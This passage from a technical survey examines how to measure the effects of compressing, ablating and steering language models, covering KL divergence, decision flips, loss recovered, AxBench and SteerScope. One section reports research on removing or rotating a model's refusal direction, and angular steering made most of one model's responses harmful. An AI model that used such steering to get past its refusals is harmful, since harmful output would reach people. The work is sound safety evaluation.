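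Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. On Wikipedia text, the quantised models' per-token log-probabilities looked like the originals' with symmetric noise added, and Dutta and colleagues point out that such noise cancels in the average. It cancels exactly only if it applies directly to the correct tokens' log-probabilities. Noise in the logits also changes the softmax denominator, which raises average loss slightly, at second order in the noise.

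Whether flips matter depends on how the model will be used. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely matches the model's intended job. For other uses, they cite results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored by GPT-4, where the models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. Although the scores come from another language model, they suggest that a compressed model can match the original on multiple-choice accuracy and still write worse.

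### Which distance predicts changed decisions

Dutta and colleagues recommend both KL divergence and flips, and found that the two ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU (a rank correlation of 0.981). Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, checked how far such a relation extends, using 802 copies of 19 open models altered by methods including quantisation, pruning, layer removal and adding random noise to the weights. Unlike Dutta and colleagues' flips, Felicio's flip rate is the share of positions in a text at which the most probable next token changes, whether or not either token is correct.

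The best predictor was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

In the invented example, where the probabilities of Paris, Rome and London change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.2. Across the 802 copies, the share of top tokens that changed (the flip rate) divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. A reported total variation of 0.03 therefore means that about 3% of the top tokens changed.

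KL divergence is harder to interpret because small changes in the logits affect it only at second order, whereas they affect the flip rate at first order. Flips therefore grow roughly with the square root of KL. This relation was tight within one model and one kind of text, but the multiplier varied about fourfold between models and texts. Papers average KL over tokens before anyone takes the square root, and Felicio attributes most of the dependence on the text to this order. Suppose one text has a KL divergence of 0.01 at every token, and another has 1.0 at 1% of the tokens and zero elsewhere. Both have an average KL of 0.01, but the average of the square roots is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the second should have far fewer flips. GSM8K resembles the second text because a few tokens account for most of its divergence.

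Comparing KL divergence between papers can rank compressed models in the wrong order. When two compressed models came from different base models and were tested on different texts, and their flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL ranked the one with fewer flips as worse 11% of the time. Total variation did so 1% of the time. Total variation tracked flips less closely on computer code, where two of three newly tested models had fewer flips than it predicted.

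The ratio of 1.05 doesn't apply to every intervention. Felicio found that compression changes the gap between the two leading tokens much as random noise does, but a targeted intervention may not. In the three-city example, multiplying all the logits by 1.1 gives a total variation of 0.03 but can't cause a flip, because the order of the tokens stays the same. Ablating an entropy neuron has much the same effect. To find out whether such an intervention changed any decisions, a researcher has to count the flips.

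A flip rate also doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. For this reason, Felicio makes claims only about agreement with the original model, and cites 2026 work in which KL divergence tracked how much models disagreed but not the direction of the disagreement.

### Higher accuracy with higher loss

Some interventions raise accuracy and loss together. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER, which simplifies a single weight matrix. Any matrix W is a sum of simple matrices,

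$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

in which the singular value σᵢ sets the size of each term. LASER keeps the k largest terms and discards the rest, sometimes 99% of them. There is no further training. Sharma and colleagues searched over layers, types of matrix and values of k for the combination with the highest accuracy on a fifth of each dataset, and then reported results on the other four-fifths. The gains are therefore not just luck in the search.

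| Model and test | Accuracy | Loss on the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact (facts) | 13.1% → 24.0% | 5.78 → 5.05 |
| GPT-J, FEVER (checking claims) | 50.2% → 56.2% | 1.24 → 1.27 |
| GPT-J, gender of a person from a biography | 70.9% → 97.5% | 3.86 → 4.20 |
| RoBERTa, profession from a biography | 64.5% → 72.5% | 4.91 → 6.44 |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 50.5% → 56.2% | 0.95 → 1.04 |

Of the 24 combinations of model and test in the paper, six had higher accuracy and higher loss.

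In the gender result, the model is right 97.5% of the time but has a loss of 4.20, probably because the two metrics cover different sets of words. Accuracy on this test compares the correct answer only with the other candidate answer. If the loss did the same, each right answer would have a loss of at most ln 2, and the few wrong ones would need an average loss of about 140 nats to bring the overall average to 4.20. The loss must therefore also reflect the probability that the model gave to all the other tokens in the vocabulary.

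A loss of 3.86 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.021 for the correct word, and a loss of 4.20 to 0.015. In an invented example, the original model gives the correct word a probability of 0.021 and the wrong word 0.025, and after LASER these fall to 0.015 and 0.005. The correct word is now three times as likely as the wrong one, even though both have become less likely. The edited model is therefore better for choosing between the two words, but when it generates text freely, it is even less likely than before to produce either of them.

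Sharma and colleagues also checked GPT-J's perplexity on the Pile, the text it was trained on. It rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when they reduced the input matrices of the feed-forward networks, and from 4.8 to 4.9 when they reduced the output matrices. The larger rise is about 0.04 nats per token. They call this slight and suggest that adjusting the temperature might remove it, but that would only correct errors of scale. Because perplexity reflects the average loss, the same rise could also come from a 4-nat increase in loss on one token in a hundred.

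The LASER paper's account of what the method removes helps explain why the metrics differ. GPT-J mostly recovered facts that appear rarely in its training data. Before the intervention, its wrong answers to these questions were often very common words such as "the" or "of". When the matrix kept only its small terms, the model answered with either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when the question asked for one. The paper hypothesises that the small terms compete with the correct answer, producing a generic compromise. A common word is a poor answer to a question about someone's mother tongue but a good guess in ordinary text, so removing a push towards common words could plausibly improve the model's factual answers and slightly worsen its predictions on the Pile.

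On CounterFact, Sharma and colleagues report that once the model answered a question correctly at one level of reduction, it also answered it correctly at stronger levels. Dutta and colleagues, by contrast, saw answers change in both directions under quantisation, from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

### A handful of neurons

Ablating neurons one after another shows how the metrics behave on the way to a complete breakdown. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked neurons by how strongly they reacted to noise in the input, and then set the top ones to zero, adding one at a time. In a 70-billion-parameter model, a version of Llama fine-tuned by DeepSeek, three neurons were enough to destroy it. Asked for the capital of France, it gave these probabilities to "Paris":

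| Neurons set to zero | Probability of "Paris" | Rank of "Paris" | Loss on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.738 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.000005 | 30,698 | 12.2 |

Accuracy on this question does not change between the first neuron and the second, although the loss more than doubles. After the third neuron, all the metrics agree. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rises from 7.9 to about 22,000, and its score on each of seven benchmarks is exactly zero.

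One of the seven, GPQA Diamond, has four options per question, so a model that guessed would score about 25%, as the heavily pruned models did on MMLU. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer produced anything the scoring program could read as an answer. If the program had picked the most probable of the four letters, the score would probably have been near 25%, and the damage would have looked like a loss of knowledge.

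The same experiments show a limit of ablating one component at a time, whatever the metric. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical neurons and an original perplexity of 17.9. Removing any one of them raised perplexity to 18.5 at most, so a study that tested each neuron separately would have ranked all four as minor. Removing any three raised it to 24.9 at most, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Guessing evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so the model was confidently wrong about the next token.

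In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found that output quality and perplexity disagree before the model breaks down. They studied models that describe images and scored each description with CLIP, a separate network that measures how well a text matches a picture. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, they ranked the language model's neurons by activation size and set the top ones to zero. On pictures of cars, zeroing the first four neurons lowered the CLIP score from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed stable. Lu and colleagues treat scores below 22 as no better than a random pairing of image and text, so the descriptions were already useless before perplexity rose. When the fifth neuron was zeroed, perplexity jumped from about 2 to more than 8,000, and the model produced only the end-of-text token.

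Part of the reason may be how Lu and colleagues measured perplexity. They describe it as a test of whether the ablated model can still follow the original model's output. In such a test, the model predicts each token from correct preceding text, so one bad prediction doesn't affect the next. When it writes a description itself, a stray token becomes part of the text it continues. Their samples from this stage contain stray fragments such as "archivi". However, their formula for perplexity refers to text that the ablated model generates, and low perplexity on a model's own text is little evidence of quality. On either reading, stable perplexity is weak support for their claim that the model kept most of its comprehension at this stage.

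They also ablated the parts of the model that process the image. This required ablating far more neurons, for example 4,000 of the 4,096 in the component that passes image information to LLaVA's language model. For cars, the CLIP score then fell from 30.8 to 19.7, and perplexity rose from 2.26 to 4.52. Lu and colleagues call perplexity stable here because it did not rise tenfold. But it doubled, which is a rise in loss of 0.69 nats per token, about 17 times the rise that Sharma and colleagues reported for LASER.

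A CLIP score near 20 with moderate perplexity can come from either a fluent description of the wrong thing or broken text, so someone has to read the output to tell which it is.

### Internal distances and predictions

Some studies measure an ablation by how much it changes the model's internal vectors, which can disagree with how much it changes the model's predictions. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) gave three models pairs of sentences that use a word in two senses, such as a river bank and a bank that takes deposits. They compared the two uses by the cosine distance between the word's residual-stream vectors, which depends on the angle between them, and by the KL divergence between the next-token predictions. The KL divergence here is between two sentences in the same model, not between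 a changed model and the original. They then zeroed one layer's activations at a time and recorded how much of each distance disappeared in later layers.

| Llama-3.2-3B: layers ablated | Reduction in cosine distance | Reduction in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 8% | 100% |
| Middle | 14% | 100% |
| Late | 4% | 95% |

Removing any layer from Llama left the two senses separate in its vectors but almost indistinguishable in its predictions. In GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-32B, the two measures mostly fell together. Ablating early layers removed nearly all of the separation, while ablating late ones removed about 5–10%.

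Cosine distance can miss changes that matter for the prediction because it weights every direction equally. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02, but if the unembedding matrix uses only the second entry, they lead to opposite predictions. Two vectors can also have a large cosine distance and lead to similar predictions, if they differ mainly in directions that hardly affect the matrix's output.

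There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap in Llama. First, its KL values in the last layers were extreme, some of them infinite, and a percentage reduction from a huge starting value can mislead. A fall from 500 nats to 25 is a 95% reduction, but 25 nats is still an enormous difference between two predictions. Second, the description of the ablation is puzzling. Zeroing the whole residual stream would erase everything the earlier layers had computed, which fits the losses of around 100% in GPT-2 and Qwen but not Llama's 8%. The contrast between the models needs to be replicated before anyone attributes it to how they work.

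An intervention can also leave fluent conversation intact while harming performance on harder tasks. Anthropic describes an experiment connected with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) in which researchers blocked what they call the J-space, a set of representations in its model Claude. These hold a concept such as "France" in a form the model can use for many purposes, including recalling the capital or the currency. With the J-space blocked, Claude "still interacted normally" but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts don't depend on the J-space, so testing any of these would have revealed little damage. Average loss might still have changed, though, because normal conversation is too loose a standard to rule that out.

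### Loss recovered

When researchers replace part of a model with a substitute, they often report the damage relative to the damage from ablating that part. The most common substitute is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, ideally directions with a recognisable meaning. The researcher feeds this reconstruction to the rest of the model in place of the original activation. The score is

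$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_{\text{ablated}} - \ell_{\text{substitute}}}{\ell_{\text{ablated}} - \ell_{\text{original}}}$$

It is 100% if the substitute does no damage and 0% if it is no better than the ablation.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats, which rises to 3.2 when a substitute replaces one of its parts. If ablating that part gives a loss of 11.0, the substitute recovers 7.8 of the 8.0 nats that ablation adds, or 97.5%. If ablating it gives 5.0, the substitute recovers 1.8 of 2.0 nats, or 90%. The substitute raises the loss by 0.2 nats in both cases, so the percentages differ only because the ablation changed, perhaps from zero ablation to mean ablation.

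| Loss after ablation | Loss recovered by the same substitute |
|---|---|
| 11.0 | 97.5% |
| 5.0 | 90% |
| 3.89 | 77.5% |
| 3.1 | −100% |

The third row uses the median ratio that Li and Janson found for components of GPT-2 small, where optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation. The last row could come from a layer whose removal barely harms the model. A good substitute for an unimportant layer can score worse than a poor substitute for an important one, so scores from different layers aren't comparable.

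The raw increase of 0.2 nats, which corresponds to a 22% rise in perplexity, is more useful than any of these percentages. Dahiya and Blondin measured a loss of 2.677 for Pythia 160M at step 10,000. Adding 0.2 would return the loss to a level the model passed between steps 3,000 and 5,000, so a substitute with 97.5% loss recovered could undo the improvement from more than half of the training steps up to that point.

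Loss recovered also has the faults of average loss, so a substitute that ruins a rare ability but slightly improves predictions of common words can score 100% or more. Replacing each loss in the formula with the KL divergence from the original model keeps the score from exceeding 100%, but the score still depends just as much on the choice of ablation.

A high score doesn't guarantee a useful substitute either. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that gains on measures of this kind did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. This is unsurprising, because a sparse autoencoder can preserve the model's predictions without splitting its activations into directions that a person could interpret or use.

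### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

The faithfulness score for circuits has the same form as loss recovered, with logit difference in place of loss, but it depends on the ablation in two ways. The ablation sets the score's zero point and also determines what the circuit receives from the rest of the model during the test.

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4.0 between the right name and the wrong one, and a researcher tests the same circuit with three kinds of ablation.

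| Value given to everything outside the circuit | Logit difference of the circuit | Logit difference with everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Average over many prompts | 3.4 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Output from a prompt with the names swapped | 3.4 | −4.0 | 92.5% |

Zero ablation gives a low score because the circuit's components receive inputs they never had in training. Mean ablation restores more normal inputs, including information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit then only has to choose between the names. With the names swapped, the circuit's result is the same as with mean ablation, but the score is higher because the fully ablated model now gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, which lowers the bottom of the scale.

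Two other choices can matter as much: whether to ablate a whole attention head, which removes its effect on every later component, or only the connections outside the circuit, and whether to ablate at every token or only at the positions where the circuit is supposed to act. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that small changes to the ablation caused large changes in the scores, so a claim that one circuit is more faithful than another holds only if both scores come from the same ablation. The claim is stronger if the ranking stays the same under a different ablation.

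## Steering a model: target behaviour against side effects

Anyone testing a steering method has to measure both whether the intended behaviour appeared and what else changed, because it is easy to score perfectly on just one of these. For example, a method that does nothing has no side effects, and a method that makes the model repeat a target word forever always produces that word.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, came close to this extreme when they steered four models towards simple topics such as yoga and coffee. They had each model continue a text for 30 tokens and counted a success if the topic word appeared. At one strength, Gemma 2 2B continued a sentence about an upcoming vacation with yoga retreats in Costa Rica. At a slightly higher strength, it gave "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" as the name of a favourite song and then kept repeating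 the word. Both outputs count as successes, but another language model, used to rate coherence separately, gave the first a 7 and the second a 3.

The two best methods overall succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time while coherence stayed near the unsteered level. Neither they nor the other methods did as well as asking the model to talk about the topic. The models are old and the topics are single words, but larger benchmarks have since compared steering with prompting again.

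### The AxBench score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, put both measurements into one number. They steer Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards each of 500 concepts while the models answer ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini rates every response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

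$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5.

| Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary average | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

An unsteered model usually gets the scores in the last row, because it answers well but nothing prompts it to mention the concept. An ordinary average would give it the same 1.33 as a model that writes gibberish about the right concept, and would rank both above a model that scores 1 on everything.

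AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's ratings and then averages across responses. Averaging the ratings first can give a different result. Suppose half of a model's responses have ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and the other half 0, 2 and 2. The average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. But no response both expresses the concept and answers the question, so every response scores 0 on AxBench, and so does the model.

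For most methods, the strength of steering is a free choice. For each concept, Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths, pick the best one using half of the instructions and report the score on the other half. That way, a strength that was merely lucky on the first half gets no credit for it. These are the average scores for some of the methods:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting: another model writes an instruction to mention the concept | 0.894 |
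| LoReFT: fine-tuning that learns small edits to the activations | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1: a vector trained both to detect the concept and to steer | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.165 |
| A vector trained only on language-modelling loss | 0.026 |

The average doesn't show how often a method works. Prompting's 0.894 could mean that about 45% of the responses were perfect, or that about 89% were rated 1 on everything, with the rest scoring 0 in either case.

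The low score in the last row is consistent with the concern that minimising average loss on text trains a vector to imitate style instead of the concept. But the loss can't be the whole explanation, because ReFT-r1 also trains on language-modelling loss, along with other terms, and scores 20 times as high.

How well a direction detects a concept is also a poor predictor of how well it steers. Choosing the sparse autoencoder direction that best separated text with the concept from text without it raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

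### Comparing methods over a range of strengths

In the AxBench experiments, response relevance fell steadily for every method as steering strength increased. Expression of the concept rose and then fell with steering at an earlier layer, but mostly kept rising with steering at a later one. Rankings based on a single strength may therefore change at another strength.

Suppose methods A and B have side effects of 0.04 and 0.07 when both reach a concept score of 0.6, but 0.15 and 0.09 when both reach 1.0. A is better for a weak effect and B for a strong one. Comparing the methods at the same nominal strength wouldn't be fair, because the units differ. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues' evaluation suite, strength settings run from 0.04 to 1 for one method and from 1 to 200 for another.

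SteerScope covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models. It has 15 metrics. One is expression of the concept, scored as in AxBench, and three deal with training data and prompts in other languages. The other eleven measure side effects:

- relevance and fluency, rated by GPT-4o-mini;
- accuracy on MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH and IFEval (following exact instructions);
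- TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions;
- two measures of social bias;
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones.

Yang and colleagues combine these eleven into one number:

$$\text{side effects} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^{\text{unsteered}}-x_j^{\text{steered}}}{s_j}$$

Here x_j is the score on metric j and s_j is the width of its scale, which is 2 for the judge's ratings and 1 for the rest. For metrics where a lower score is better, the order of subtraction is reversed. A result of 0.10 means the metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their scales.

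They then plot this number against expression of the concept at every strength. One method dominates another if it produces more of the concept with fewer side effects. No activation method dominated prompting on either model. Stronger target behaviour generally came with larger side effects. Trained interventions usually had a better trade-off than directions computed from average activations or taken from a sparse autoencoder.

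This doesn't mean that prompting has the largest effect. A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt by steering every layer with a strength that varies from token to token, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, on a scale of 0 to 2. Its side effects came to 0.11 and 0.12. It also beat prompting on the AxBench score. The results for English prompts in SteerScope's language test show how:

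| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 |

A-PSR reduces relevance four to five times as much as prompting does and still gets the higher score. This is possible because the score is a harmonic mean, which drops much more for a missing concept than for a partly relevant answer. In an invented case, a prompt brings out the concept perfectly in 70% of responses, fails in the other 30% and has no side effects, for a score of 1.4. A vector that expresses the concept every time but makes every answer only partly relevant scores 1.5. Which is better depends on whether the user minds a missed concept more than a partly relevant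 answer, and AxBench's scoring treats the missed concept as worse.

A user can adjust the strength of activation steering, while the prompting baseline has only one setting. The score doesn't capture this advantage. Someone who needs more of the concept than the prompt produces may accept A-PSR's side effects.

### What the combined score leaves out

An average of eleven side effects, like average loss, can hide a few large changes. A-PSR's 0.12 would result if every metric got worse by 12% of its scale, or if two got worse by 66% and the other nine didn't change. A method that reduced all text to gibberish and changed nothing else would score only 0.09, because fluency is one metric in eleven. Gibberish would hardly affect several of the others, since SteerScope takes the answers to MMLU, SuperGLUE, TruthfulQA and the bias questions from the logits of the answer options rather than from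 generated text.

The scales also understate some damage. If a model fell from 60% on MMLU to the 25% it would get by guessing, it would have lost everything the test measures, but the combined score would rise by only 0.03. On a few metrics, damage can even improve the score. A model that answered the bias questions at random would show almost no bias, and a model that could no longer write a sentence would be unable to comply with harmful requests.

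Yang and colleagues checked whether their conclusion depends on weighting all eleven metrics equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often prompting remained undominated.

| How the weights were drawn | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Any combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly concentrated on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

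The verdict is very robust for someone who cares about all the metrics. It is weaker for someone who cares about only one or two, since in about 11% of the lopsided draws of weights for the smaller model, some other method produced more of the concept with fewer side effects. A company that uses a model only for mathematics should look at the MATH curve and ignore the average. Reweighting can't correct for side effects that none of the eleven metrics measures.

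The ranking of methods changes from one metric to another. The metrics agreed more on the larger model than on the smaller one. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the larger model can answer harder questions, which draw on several abilities at once, so damage to one ability lowers scores on many tests. The smaller model gets many of those questions wrong with or without steering. The rate of refusing harmless requests was an exception to this agreement. It correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other metrics, so the method that does least harm to a model's knowledge may be one of the worst for needless refusals.

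Some side effects were improvements. Weak steering with certain methods raised MMLU accuracy on the smaller model, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues infer that the steered concept interacts with the tested ability, since a generic benefit from small disturbances would appear in both directions. This is reasonable, but a shift towards certain answer letters, like the one Tan and colleagues observed in Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, would also reverse with the direction. Shuffling the order of the options would help distinguish the two explanations.

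Three of the metrics, including the one for the target behaviour, rely on GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The evidence that it is a good judge comes from AxBench, where five people each rated 30 responses. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 among the people. The judge is therefore about as good as another person, but people don't agree very closely on these ratings. Averaging over thousands of responses removes most of the effect of random disagreement, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias. The relevance rating is also based only on whether the response is on topic, so a false answer can get full marks.

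Bhalla and colleagues found closer agreement between their judge and people, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.94 depending on the model that wrote the text. Agreement may have been easier because they used a single rating of coherence, on text that ranged from normal to completely repetitive.

The choice of models limits the conclusion more. Both models belong to one family from 2024, and SteerScope applies every single-layer method at layer 20. In the AxBench results for the 2B model, difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20, so simple vectors might do noticeably better at other layers. A-PSR acts on all layers, so the fixed layer doesn't put it at a disadvantage. Prompting improved from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while most activation methods improved much less or got worse. Prompting's lead could be even larger on current models, but two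 sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend.

### Other languages and smaller training sets

A steering strength that works well on the test prompts may work badly on others. Yang and colleagues fixed one strength for each method, based on results on the original test prompts, and then gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language.

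The target effect mostly survived the change of language, but the side effects grew. On the 2B model, 11 of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare lost more relevance in the new languages than in English, and 9 of the 13 lost more fluency. On the 9B model, relevance fell further for 14 of 15 methods. Difference of means on the 2B model is the clearest case:

| | English | Other languages |
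|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept | 0.314 | 0.309 |
| Loss of relevance | 0.265 | 0.606 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.260 | 0.578 |
| Gain in AxBench score | 0.219 | 0.101 |

The vector loses more than half of its benefit on the AxBench score when the language changes. A researcher who measured only the concept would miss this loss and report that the vector works equally well in every language. Prompting kept its full benefit on the 2B model and 95% of it on the 9B model, although it also lost some relevance. These figures are valid only if GPT-4o-mini judges Korean as reliably as English, which the comparison with human raters doesn't establish.

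The amount of training data can reverse a ranking too. A-PSR's lead over prompting comes from training on 144 labelled examples per concept. With only 24, it was clearly behind prompting, which needs no examples. A-PSR raised the AxBench score by 0.628 on the 2B model and 0.914 on the 9B model, compared with 0.785 and 1.062 for prompting. This test used other concepts, and the models always picked the most probable token, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

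*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) chooses a steering strength on separate calibration data, then keeps it fixed while testing control under normal conditions, preservation of the model's abilities, and robustness under stress. A sweep over strengths shows the best trade-off a method can offer, while a fixed strength shows what users would get if nobody readjusted the method for each new kind of prompt. Yang and colleagues object that *FaithSteer-BENCH* uses only one strength and doesn't cover language quality or safety. A developer who wants to release a steered model would need to run a sweep first and then test at a fixed strength.

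### Effects on other behaviours

A model steered to be concise might keep its MMLU accuracy but stop warning users when it is unsure. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes across 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

For each behaviour, they made a difference-of-means vector and kept it if it reliably changed that behaviour, which left 47 to 52 vectors per model. They found the range of steering strengths over which the text stayed intact and generated responses at five strengths within it. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every response from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. The slope of each score against steering strength shows how much steering one behaviour changes another.

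Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

The number of side effects depends on how finely one divides up behaviour. If steering makes a model more thorough, longer explanations are hardly a separate side effect. Ong and colleagues estimate that the effects have only about five independent dimensions. A single pattern, in which the model elaborates more or becomes terser, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the effects. This pattern doesn't seem to come from the judge, because the strongest pattern in its scores for unsteered text explained no more than 10% of the variance.

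Comparing steering vectors with each other is a popular but poor shortcut for predicting whether they have similar effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of five alternatives explained 23%. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

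Similarity measures fail to predict side effects partly because side effects aren't symmetric. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Any similarity measure gives the same value in both directions, so it must get the sign of one of these effects wrong. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had opposite signs. In the remaining pairs, a symmetric measure could have predicted both signs, so asymmetry explains only part of the failure.

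Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects without steering the model, by modelling how a change to the activations spreads through later layers. They predicted the direction of the major side effects correctly in 68–78% of cases. Such forecasts could help decide which behaviours to test first, but they can't replace the tests, because at least a fifth of them were wrong.

### Answers in the wrong format

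A steered model may also get a lower accuracy score because it writes its answers differently. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) controlled refusal in six models by rotating their activations to a chosen angle within a fixed plane. At angles from 160° to 280°, Qwen2.5-3B did worse on all of the paper's benchmarks. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, it often wrote the correct answer but not in the format required by the strict scoring rule. A flexible rule, which takes the last number in the response, gave a much higher score.

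In an invented example, an unsteered model solves 60 of 100 problems and formats all 60 answers correctly. The steered model solves 55 but formats only 25 of those answers correctly. Strict accuracy, which counts only correctly formatted answers, falls by 35 points, although the steered model solves only five fewer problems. A flexible rule that takes the last number in the output ignores formatting but makes other mistakes. If the question asks how many apples there are and the model writes "12 apples, shared by 3 children", the rule picks 3. Reporting accuracy under both rules separates most of the formatting problem from the loss of ability. If another program has to read the output, the strict score is the one that matters in practice.

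Format can't explain the fall on the other benchmarks. Vu and Nguyen attribute that fall to other features that lie in the same plane, and they think smaller models are more prone to such interference.

The scoring rule can mislead about the target behaviour too. Their simplest measure of refusal looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" in responses to harmful requests. They also used HarmBench, a classifier that checks whether the response is actually harmful. For Qwen2.5-14B, the two give very different pictures of directional ablation, which removes the refusal direction altogether:

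| Qwen2.5-14B | Responses with a refusal phrase | Responses that HarmBench classifies as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 98% | 2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 10% | 3% |
| Angular steering | 0% | 72% |

According to the classifier, removing the direction had almost no effect on whether the model complied, although counting refusal phrases would suggest that both interventions stop the model from refusing. With the direction removed, the model may have declined in other words or written nonsense, and neither metric can distinguish these cases.

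Vu and Nguyen's findings on side effects are more favourable than SteerScope's. Apart from Qwen2.5-3B, the models mostly kept their accuracy at every angle, and some scores rose above the unsteered level. But each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. With six models, six benchmarks and 36 angles, some scores would beat the unsteered model by chance. The results rule out a collapse in accuracy for most of the models, but a loss of a few points is still possible.

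They also compare their method only with other ways of steering, not with prompting, so their results don't contradict SteerScope's main finding. Their target, refusal, is a single behaviour with an unusually clear direction in the activations, while SteerScope averages over hundreds of concepts. Steering may do better on such narrow targets. Wu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Karvonen and colleagues in which the goal was to stop a model from using regular expressions in code. In that work, no competing method beat sparse autoencoders on both control and preserved ability.

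## Entropy and perplexity as checks on steered text

Ratings from a judge model cost money and reflect the judge's biases, so researchers often check steered text with perplexity or entropy instead. Papers use these two terms for four different measurements.

| Measurement | Text | Model that supplies the probabilities | Fault it detects best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on human text | Written by people, the same before and after steering | Steered | General damage to prediction |
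| Perplexity of generated text | Written by the steered model | Unsteered | Broken grammar and stray tokens |
| Next-token entropy | Either | Steered | A change in confidence |
| n-gram entropy | Written by the steered model | None | Repetition |

Loss on human text can stay nearly unchanged when the model's own writing breaks down, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. A steered model could start repeating itself after generating 20 tokens and still predict the next word of a news article about as well as it did before steering.

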